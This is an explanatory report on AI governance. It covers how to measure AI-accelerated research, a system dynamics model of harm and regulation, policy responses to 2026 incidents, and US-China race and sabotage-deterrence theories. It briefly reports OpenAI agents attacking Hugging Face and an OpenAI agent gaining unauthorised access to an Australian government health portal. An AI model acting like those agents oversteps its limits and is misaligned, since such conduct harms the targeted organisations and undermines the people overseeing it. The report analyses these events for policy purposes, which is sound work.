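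Some of this would be difficult, since random trials would mean withholding chips or models from teams that want them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier first step, in which a company asks its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, then adding AI researchers probably would too, and computing power is the constraint to monitor.

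The measurements would also go out of date, because each link changes as models improve and companies reorganise around them. A value below the threshold in September could exceed it by the following spring, so a regular series of studies is much more useful than a single one.

Companies have reasons to keep the results to themselves. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable concern about research methods, but it is less convincing for a summary figure, such as the share of spending that goes on running AI, because a rival could learn little from it about how to copy the work. Without such figures, a company could cross the threshold months before anyone outside knew. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor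 key metrics, and they could check how strong these links are without publishing the research methods.

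## A simulation of AI progress, public harm and regulation

Faster AI progress also leaves governments less time to respond to harm. In early 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme, built a system dynamics model of this problem. In the model, advances in AI cause harm, harm makes the public angry, and public anger leads to rules that slow the advances. Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues described the model in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* on 18 June, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

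The announcement *AI Safety Camp 11* gives the project's aim as mapping the routes to an international treaty that would pause AI development, with lessons for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Will Petillo led the project. A year earlier, the podcaster Jacob Hames had introduced him as the leader of PauseAI's onboarding team. The announcement also says that the model would not assume a treaty was the best policy, but the builders' sympathies still matter because much of the model rests on their judgement.

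### From stories to equations

The team first tried to build the model directly in Insight Maker, an online simulation tool, but got lost in detailed subsystems that did not fit together. They made more progress once they wrote down causal stories, which are plain-English accounts of how one thing leads to another. In one story, AI companies become important to the economy, use their money to lobby against restrictions, and so keep growing. Half the team searched the literature for evidence for and against the stories, while the other half drew maps of how the main ones connected. The team wrote equations only after settling on a map.

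Writing the equations exposed gaps in the stories. To run the simulation, the team had to specify how much regulation a given level of public concern would produce, and how soon. Those details can be left out of an essay. When the team could not specify them, or when the simulation gave an unreasonable result, they went back to the research.

The team also had to limit the model's size, so they included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop that mattered to the regulation of AI capabilities. They split a variable into smaller parts only if it was important to the model's overall behaviour, its output clearly differed from the real world, and adding inputs would reduce that difference.

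Every variable in the simulation is on a scale from 0 to 1 to keep the mathematics simple. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence. Many of the model's assumptions stop holding at that point, so the model covers only the progress towards it. Other scales are harder to interpret. For example, it is unclear what survey result would correspond to a public grievance level of 0.4.

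The model's scales also use an "incident rate" instead of separate incidents, so one shocking attack and a steady series of small failures can produce the same number, even though politicians are likely to react to them very differently.

### Three layers and four loops

The model has three layers. The bottom layer, reality, contains the technology and the market that drive AI development. It feeds into the second layer, perception, which covers the harms people already experience and those they expect. Perception feeds into the third layer, response, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then restrains development in the bottom layer.

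Four loops run through these layers:

- AI capabilities reinforce themselves through better tools and more investment.
- Safety research also benefits from better AI, but the same advances produce systems that are harder to control.
- Harm and loss of control cause public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capabilities.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with an interest in growth obstruct it.

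The third is the balancing loop that any pause would depend on. Testing a single AI model cannot show whether this loop works, because it depends on voters, lobbyists and legislators. The team also had to include ideas from outside systems thinking. They expect safety to become a lower regulatory priority when officials think mainly about competition with a rival state, which is a claim about international relations. They also warn that developers could weaken controls on computing power by spreading a training run over many sites, which security analysts would recognise as an opponent adapting to a defence.

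### Where the response gets weaker

The team's main finding is that many steps separate an advance in AI from a rule, and each one weakens and delays the response. The public may not hear about an incident. People who hear about it may not get angry, angry people may not pressure politicians, and politicians under pressure may pass a weak law. The team therefore places high value on anything that skips a step or speeds one up. They argue that bills requiring only transparency could be important if they help governments react sooner to the next incident, even though such bills may look too mild to matter.

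They consider it even more important for some step to amplify the response. The public might react more strongly than an incident itself warrants, perhaps because people misunderstand it or because they correctly see it as a sign of worse to come. Politicians might also do more than voters demand.

Petillo and colleagues support this with a much smaller model, which contains only a growing capacity and something that limits it. They describe how it behaves in words and graphs, and the following equations fit that description:

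d*C*/d*t* = *a*(*C* − *L*)

d*L*/d*t* = *b*(*C* − *L*)

Here *C* is the capacity, such as AI capability, and *L* is the strength of the limits on it. The number *a* sets how fast the gap between them, *C* − *L*, produces more capacity, and *b* sets how fast it produces stronger limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at the rate *a* − *b*. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gap closes and growth stops.

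The table starts with *C* = 1, *L* = 0 and *a* = 0.5 per year. The units are arbitrary and unrelated to the 0-to-1 scales of the full model.

| *b* (a year) | *C* after 5 years | *C* after 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | Levels off at 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | Grows in a straight line |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 23 | Grows exponentially |

Petillo and colleagues emphasise that only the ratio of *b* to *a* determines which kind of curve appears, and that everything else just changes the scale. That is correct, but the scale can matter more than the shape. If AI became uncontrollable at a capacity of 3, levelling off at 6 would be too late to prevent it.

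In the small model, modest losses at each step can together let capacity grow without limit. Suppose *b* would be 1 if nothing were lost, but each of the five steps between harm and regulation passes on only 80% of the response. Then *b* falls to 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, which is below 0.5, so capacity grows without limit. If each step passes on 90%, *b* is about 0.59 and growth eventually stops. A single strong reaction can also stop growth. If four steps pass on 80% and the fifth amplifies the response by half, *b* is 0.8⁴ × 1.5 ≈ 0.61.

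### What happens when the limits arrive late

The equations above assume that the limits respond at once. The rest of this calculation adds a delay, and it is this report's own derivation. Suppose regulators react to the gap as it was some time *τ* ago. Writing *G* for the gap, the equations become

d*G*/d*t* = *aG*(*t*) − *bG*(*t* − *τ*).

With no delay, the gap closes smoothly whenever *b* is larger than *a*. With a delay, regulators keep tightening the rules after the gap has closed, and then keep loosening them after it has opened again. At the border between swings that die out and swings that grow, the gap oscillates at a constant size with some frequency *ω*. This requires *a* = *b* cos *ωτ* and *ω* = *b* sin *ωτ*, so *ω* = √(*b*² − *a*²), and the longest delay at which the loop can still settle is

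*τ* = arccos(*a*/*b*) ÷ √(*b*² − *a*²).

For *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 this is about 1.2 years. If the limits begin to respond a year after the start, capacity climbs to about 2.6 before it settles at 2. If they begin after two years, it climbs to almost 6, and then the swings get larger until capacity falls below zero. A negative capacity is meaningless, so the equations are useful only for the first overshoot. That overshoot may also be worse in reality. In the equations, strong enough limits bring capacity back down, but as Petillo and colleagues point out, a company can hardly take back a model it has released for anyone to download.

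Delay also complicates the advice to amplify the response. Doubling *b* to 2 makes up for a lot of lost strength, but it cuts the longest tolerable delay from about 14 months to about 8, because a forceful reaction to old information overcorrects. If the speed of AI progress also doubled, making *a* 1 and *b* 2, the limit would be about 7 months. If only *a* doubled, *b* would no longer exceed it, and capacity would keep growing even if regulators reacted immediately. These limits depend on invented numbers and are not estimates of how long any real government has.

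### The responses to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face let outsiders compare the model with real events. The first step, from harm to public awareness, was quick, since both companies disclosed the intrusion within about ten days of its start.

The companies reacted before any legislature did. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Such a pause skips nearly all the steps in the model because it restrains development without action by voters or Congress, but the company that starts it can also end it.

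Industry employees also expressed alarm in a letter, and chief executives issued warnings. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies.

On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes it as a voluntary agreement that relies mainly on internal and external auditors, in keeping with Trump's preference for "self-policing". It had no firm dates until December, when the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum internal standards by the end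 of January, but will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

A company's promise can weaken before it is carried out, as one of OpenAI's shows. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The evaluators get access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

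Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so better access alone would not solve all of the auditors' problems.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would have required advanced AI developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

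### An election that strengthened the response

The midterm elections in November amplified the response. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. The Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists planned investigations into AI companies and a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with over two dozen members.

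The poll question combined AI with data centres, so the results don't separate voters worried about rogue agents from those worried about their electricity bills. This fits the model, in which present harms and future risks both add to public grievance. Much of the resulting pressure may therefore lead to rules about land and electricity, which could still slow AI development but would not make an agent easier to stop.

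By December the proposals in Congress were much stronger than in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, called SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. SAFE, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It was also the only one of the three with bipartisan support.

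Petillo and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to make binding rules seem less necessary. These bills are some evidence against that loop in the model, because stronger bills appeared within ten weeks of the accord. The loop could still be correct if the bills fail. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

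Some US states already have binding rules. In *United States*, Tam lists a California law in force since January 2026, a New York law that starts in January 2027, annual audits in Illinois from 2028 and a narrower law in Connecticut. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that Australia announced mandatory duties for frontier developers on 10 November. Australia was responding to a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June.

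The table shows how long after the July attack some of these measures would start to bind or guide companies. The last row assumes that Congress passes the bill in January 2027, which would be unusually fast.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Start | Months after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, auditors hired | No | End of December 2026 | 5–6 |
| White House accord, minimum standards | No | End of January 2027 | 6–7 |
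| Illinois audits | Yes | 2028 | At least 17 |
| SAFE, most measures | If passed | 18 months after passage | At least 24 |

The stronger measures come later, except for one provision of SAFE. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, that power may matter more over the next two years than the rest of the bill.

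### Why one episode cannot validate the model

The events fit the model's main finding quite well, since pledges shrank, bills stalled and the laws with the most force would take effect last. But the model would also have fitted very different events, because it allows each step to either weaken or amplify the response, and Petillo and colleagues did not predict how much of either to expect. If Congress had passed a strict law in August, they could have explained it as an amplifying step.

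Many of the responses also had other causes. California's law was in force before the attack, and New York had finalised its own in the spring. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A scandal over Nvidia and chip exports to China added to lawmakers' anger in the autumn, and Democrats would probably have gained seats in the midterms anyway. Nobody can tell how much of the response the attack caused, because nobody can observe the same six months without it.

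A real test would require the team to state in advance how much strength and time they expect each step to lose, then follow a number of incidents in several countries and compare the results. Some steps are measurable. For example, researchers could count the days from an incident to its disclosure, or calculate the share of bills with binding duties that become law. Australia took about five months to go from its own incident to announcing mandatory rules, which suggests that the losses differ a lot between countries.

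### Guesses that look like measurements

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that it makes guesses look precise. When a modeller sets public grievance at 0.4 and graphs how it changes, readers can easily forget that nobody measured it.

*The Limits to Growth* provoked this argument in the 1970s. In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked Jay Forrester's earlier model of the world economy as "measurement without data". Researchers at the University of Sussex found that steady technological improvement could postpone or prevent the collapse in the book's model. The book's defenders could answer that it had never offered a single forecast. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) describes its results as 12 possible futures.

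The objection applies more strongly to the AI model than to its predecessor. Population, food and industrial output have units, and statisticians collect figures on them, so later researchers could compare the old scenarios with what happened. That comparison is much harder to make for grievance or industry capture, which are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Petillo and colleagues reply that being specific is different from being confident. They found that the model made them less certain, because they became uncomfortable with each assumption once they had to put a number on it. They add that some system dynamics modellers build a diagram in order to run a simulation, whereas they consider the diagram their main result and use the simulation to check that the diagram is consistent.

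This is a good defence of building such a model, and the team's account of their dead ends makes it believable. It is less convincing for people who only use the finished version. The team designed the model's adjustable settings for activists and policymakers, who have not had to doubt each number and will mostly see a graph.

The method is also somewhat circular. The team revised the equations when a result seemed implausible. This is sensible for clarifying one's own beliefs, but it means the simulation's results will tend to match what its builders already thought. An activist therefore cannot cite them as independent evidence that a pause would work.

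A sensitivity analysis would help by showing which conclusions survive when the uncertain numbers are varied over a reasonable range. Petillo and colleagues call it the natural next step, but they did not have the time or the tools to do it. In the small model, for example, if *a* = 0.5 and *b* is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.8, capacity after ten years could be anything from 2.6 to 9.6, and it might level off or grow forever.

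EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* addresses a related question by simulating AI systems that build their successors, some of which cooperate with human oversight while others undermine it. With the researchers' central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% they treat as high risk. They then ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and found both safe and unsafe outcomes plausible.

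EleutherAI's analysis also identified which numbers mattered most. Halving the rate at which cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones would bring the share to just under 10%. To get the same result by detecting and fixing misbehaviour, developers would have to become three to six times as effective at it. The ranges were still partly guesses, and EleutherAI acknowledges that the work is less rigorous than most academic research, but readers can see what to measure next. An equivalent test of the pausing model would check whether a faster response to incidents still ranks among the most useful changes when the other settings vary.

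## The race between the United States and China

Petillo and colleagues expected officials to give safety a lower priority when they worry about a rival state. In Washington that rival is China, and people cite it to oppose almost any rule that would slow AI companies down. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could end in defeat, war or loss of control.

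In a race, two governments respond to each other in a feedback loop, so systems thinking should help analyse it. But governments also guess at each other's intentions, make threats and strike deals. International relations scholars have studied this behaviour for much longer, and some have used feedback loops to study it.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state that fears attack arms itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both states spend more without becoming safer, and this can happen even if neither intends to attack.

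In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, causes little alarm because it cannot be used to invade another country. Frontier AI is closer to the severe end, because a large data centre looks much the same whether its owner is training an office assistant or a system for military planning. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is also hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a confrontation.

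Jervis set out two models of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, and each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. In the deterrence model, one side does want to expand and treats any concession as a sign of weakness. A government should reassure its rival if the spiral model applies and threaten it if the deterrence model does. Neither model is always right, and a government usually has to choose before it knows which kind of rival it faces. Much of the argument about an AI race is over which model applies.

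In *System Effects* (1997), Jervis argues that results in politics often differ from what any actor intended, because the effect of an action depends on how everyone else responds to it. From 1898, for example, Germany built a battle fleet partly in the hope that it would make Britain more accommodating. Britain instead built more battleships and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, which left Germany with a larger navy but more isolated. Jervis defines a system as a set of interconnected parts that behaves differently as a whole than its parts do. This is close to the definition Meadows uses, but the parts of Jervis's systems, unlike a thermostat, act on what they expect other parts to do.

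### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, wrote the arms race down as a pair of equations in the years between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of armament, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains each side, and *g* and *h* represent standing grievances, which would lead each side to arm somewhat even if its rival had no arms.

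The equations show when a race settles down. Suppose *y* stays fixed. Then *x* stops changing once *ax* = *ky* + *g*, so every extra unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* units to *x*. By the same reasoning, every extra unit of *x* adds *l*/*b* units to *y*. One extra unit of *y* therefore comes back round the loop as

(*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) = *kl*/*ab*

further units. If this is less than 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the two sides reach a stable balance. If it is more than 1, each round is larger and the race runs away. The condition for stability is therefore *ab* > *kl*. The research loop in an earlier section had to pass the same test.

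When the race does settle, setting both rates of change to zero gives

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) ÷ (*ab* − *kl*), *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) ÷ (*ab* − *kl*).

If *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1 and *k* = *l* = 0.9, each side settles at 1.9 ÷ 0.19 = 10. If *k* and *l* are 1.1 instead, *ab* − *kl* is negative and neither side settles. The table shows both cases and two milder ones, with both sides starting from zero.

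| *k* and *l* | Each side after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | Settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.5 | 17 | 64 | Grows without limit |

At 0.9, nine-tenths of the arms exist only because each government is reacting to the other. It is also hard to tell early on which kind of race is under way, because after two years the last two rows stand at only 1.8 and 2.2.

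One side can stop a runaway race by itself, but it has to accept being somewhat behind. If *k* stays at 1.1 but the other government lowers *l* to 0.8, then *kl* = 0.88 and the race settles at 17.5 for the more reactive side and 15 for the less reactive one.

Goodwill can matter even more. If *g* and *h* are −1 instead of 1, with *k* and *l* still at 1.1, the outcome depends on where the two sides start. They disarm if each starts at 9 and race if each starts at 11.

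Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. They leave out choice and bargaining, whereas real governments anticipate reactions, bluff, offer trades and sign treaties. For instance, the equations have no term for a country selling parts to its rival, yet the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting AI chips to China and now allows sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions. The equations also describe a race with no finish line, but much of the alarm about AI comes from the belief that someone will reach one.

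### The case for racing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments of people who expect the leader in AI to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest version in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024).

He expects AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one, and writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader would then gain superhuman hacking, vast numbers of drones and missile defences good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. He thinks China could mount a very serious challenge, and he fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship's rule permanent. A comfortable American lead, he argues, would let the United States use some of that time to get safety right. Once the lead was beyond doubt, Washington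 would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on AI.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case for a coalition of democracies to gain lasting military superiority through AI. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The argument for racing is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Americans can accept it without wanting to dominate anyone. If China would build superintelligence whatever the United States did, American restraint would only change who got there first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose racing but give an example in which it looks rational. An American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a fatal loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there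 is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as a fatal loss of control. If the government puts national survival first, it will choose to build superintelligence.

The calculation's weak point is that it treats China's 20% chance of building superintelligence as fixed. In a feedback loop, that chance depends partly on what the United States does and says. If an American programme raised it to 60%, the US government would have taken a different risk from the one it thought it was taking.

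Rendall and colleagues have more practical doubts. The plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that the United States could then either intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. It also assumes that the winner would care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

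### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring states from trying to win a race that could lead to war or loss of control. They expect states to disable any rival project that seems close to giving its owner complete dominance, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. Since every state could expect its own project to be disabled, none would try for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

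MAIM would add a balancing loop to the race, with rivals pushing back harder as a project gets closer to dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what the threat would need, including red lines that a rival understands and others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the sabotage.

Most critics doubt that these conditions hold. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr draws on earlier work with two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. He also argues that a state could prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before it came, which gives both countries a reason to go faster. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on first strikes succeeding,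 while nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike would fail.

The other main objection to deterrence is that countries can't observe each other's AI progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built with much less computing power than its American rivals used.

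Poor visibility causes false alarms as well as missed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance each year of starting a secret dash for superintelligence, and that an intelligence service would detect a real one 90% of the time but also raise the alarm in 5% of ordinary years. When the alarm goes off, the chance that it is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

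Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and each side would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten ordinary years. Each government would also know that the other was making the same calculation, and might decide to strike first for fear of being attacked.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They expect states to spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them in any case, so they favour agreed steps of escalation, open talks about red lines and ways to verify what a rival is doing. They propose drawing one red line at AI research that runs without people. They say most projections have such research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that vague red lines can still deter. For example,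 no state has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that refusing to discuss sabotage would not remove the temptation. But the power grid is a poor comparison, because an attack on it would be sudden and unmistakable, whereas AI research is becoming automated gradually, which gives a government no obvious day on which to act. An objection from Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, supports this point. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, they doubt that either country could get decisively ahead, since the countries are probably only months apart. If so, there may be nothing worth striking until very late.

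The two camps also give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its data centres to discourage attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid such hardening where a rival could see it as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage can't deter a country that is immune to it. This is another case of the security dilemma, since a state might protect its data centres either as a sensible precaution or in preparation for a dash for dominance.

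An accident could look like sabotage. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own tests. If the target had been a Chinese AI laboratory, the Chinese government would have had to decide during those nine days whether the United States was attacking it. A policy of threatened sabotage would have made a deliberate attack seem more plausible. STPA would classify this problem as wrong or missing feedback, but predicting how the Chinese government might respond would require expertise in international relations.

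### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* uses the racers' own assumptions to argue against racing. It argues that three dangers follow if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments are rational and know this.

The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might judge a limited attack on data centres less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at that size. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. A rival that can keep up by stealing the models has less reason to attack, but the theft also reduces the leader's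 advantage.

The next danger is loss of control. A gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly. Such rapid improvement would also leave people the least time to work out how to control the system. Losing control of it would be especially dangerous because it could defeat every army.

The last danger is that the few people in charge of such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so an American victory might not save the democracy it was meant to protect.

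Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, an idea they take from Jervis. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, and races only because it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs give each side 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table fits their argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

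10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/9.

With those payoffs, a government would need to be only about 11% sure of its rival, so Katzke and Futerman think that even far from perfect inspection could be enough. But the 11% depends entirely on the 10, which they chose to illustrate the idea.

Katzke and Futerman's case for inspection also rests on research into why arms control is rare. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. This problem is smallest when the forbidden work looks different from civilian work and has few connections to the rest of the economy. They believe a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres. This looks doubtful in 2026, since the companies nearest to superintelligence sell their models to businesses and the public, and train them on the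 same kind of hardware that civilian work uses. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

Rendall and colleagues consider war over superintelligence a real danger but give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over ostensibly harmless research. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and about governments that hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as fiction also won't slow AI development because of it.

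### When holding back is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both dilemmas and shows what separates them. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to get superintelligence first, but adds a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The key quantity is *C*, the harm from a catastrophe measured in safe wins. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

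The table shows one state's expected payoffs, calculated from their equations for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the more capable side almost always wins. In such a contest, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
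| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 0.28, though both would get 0.50 if they paused. At *C* = 3 it is a trust dilemma, because each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. At *C* = 10 catastrophe is so bad that pausing is best whatever the rival does. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at a *C* of about 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice in either case at about 8.9.

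The severity of a catastrophe, *C*, also determines how much a state must trust its rival before pausing. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the rival will too. This threshold falls to 48% at *C* = 3 and 20% at *C* = 5. Better inspection and greater fear of catastrophe can therefore partly substitute for each other.

In the model, a lead makes the leading state more cautious but the trailing state more reckless, which complicates the plan to build up a lead and then use it to improve safety. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. It will pause if *C* is above about 1.4, even while its rival races. The trailing state has little to gain from a contest in which both are careful, so it will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level.

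Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters from leading researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the new AI safety institutes, and polls in which most Americans want superintelligence held back until it is safe. Most of this evidence comes from the West and shows concern about AI risk in general. The model depends on what a handful of leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, which is much harder to find out.

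The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that they simplified the model by including only two states, treating each as one person with one set of interests, and letting each choose only once. The 15% is their estimate from surveys of experts. Their model includes the choice that Richardson's left out, but it omits change over time, which his included.

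### How talk of a race can help to start one

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that the United States and China are in a race, which the analysis above assumes. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Mazarr has a similar impression. American officials assume that they are ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

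The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier interest groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat and had reasons to exaggerate it.

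Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has cited this as a reason not to pause. But Alibaba is a company with customers and shareholders, and its plans do not show what the Chinese government wants. The government might still be hiding its real aims, as a state in a race would.

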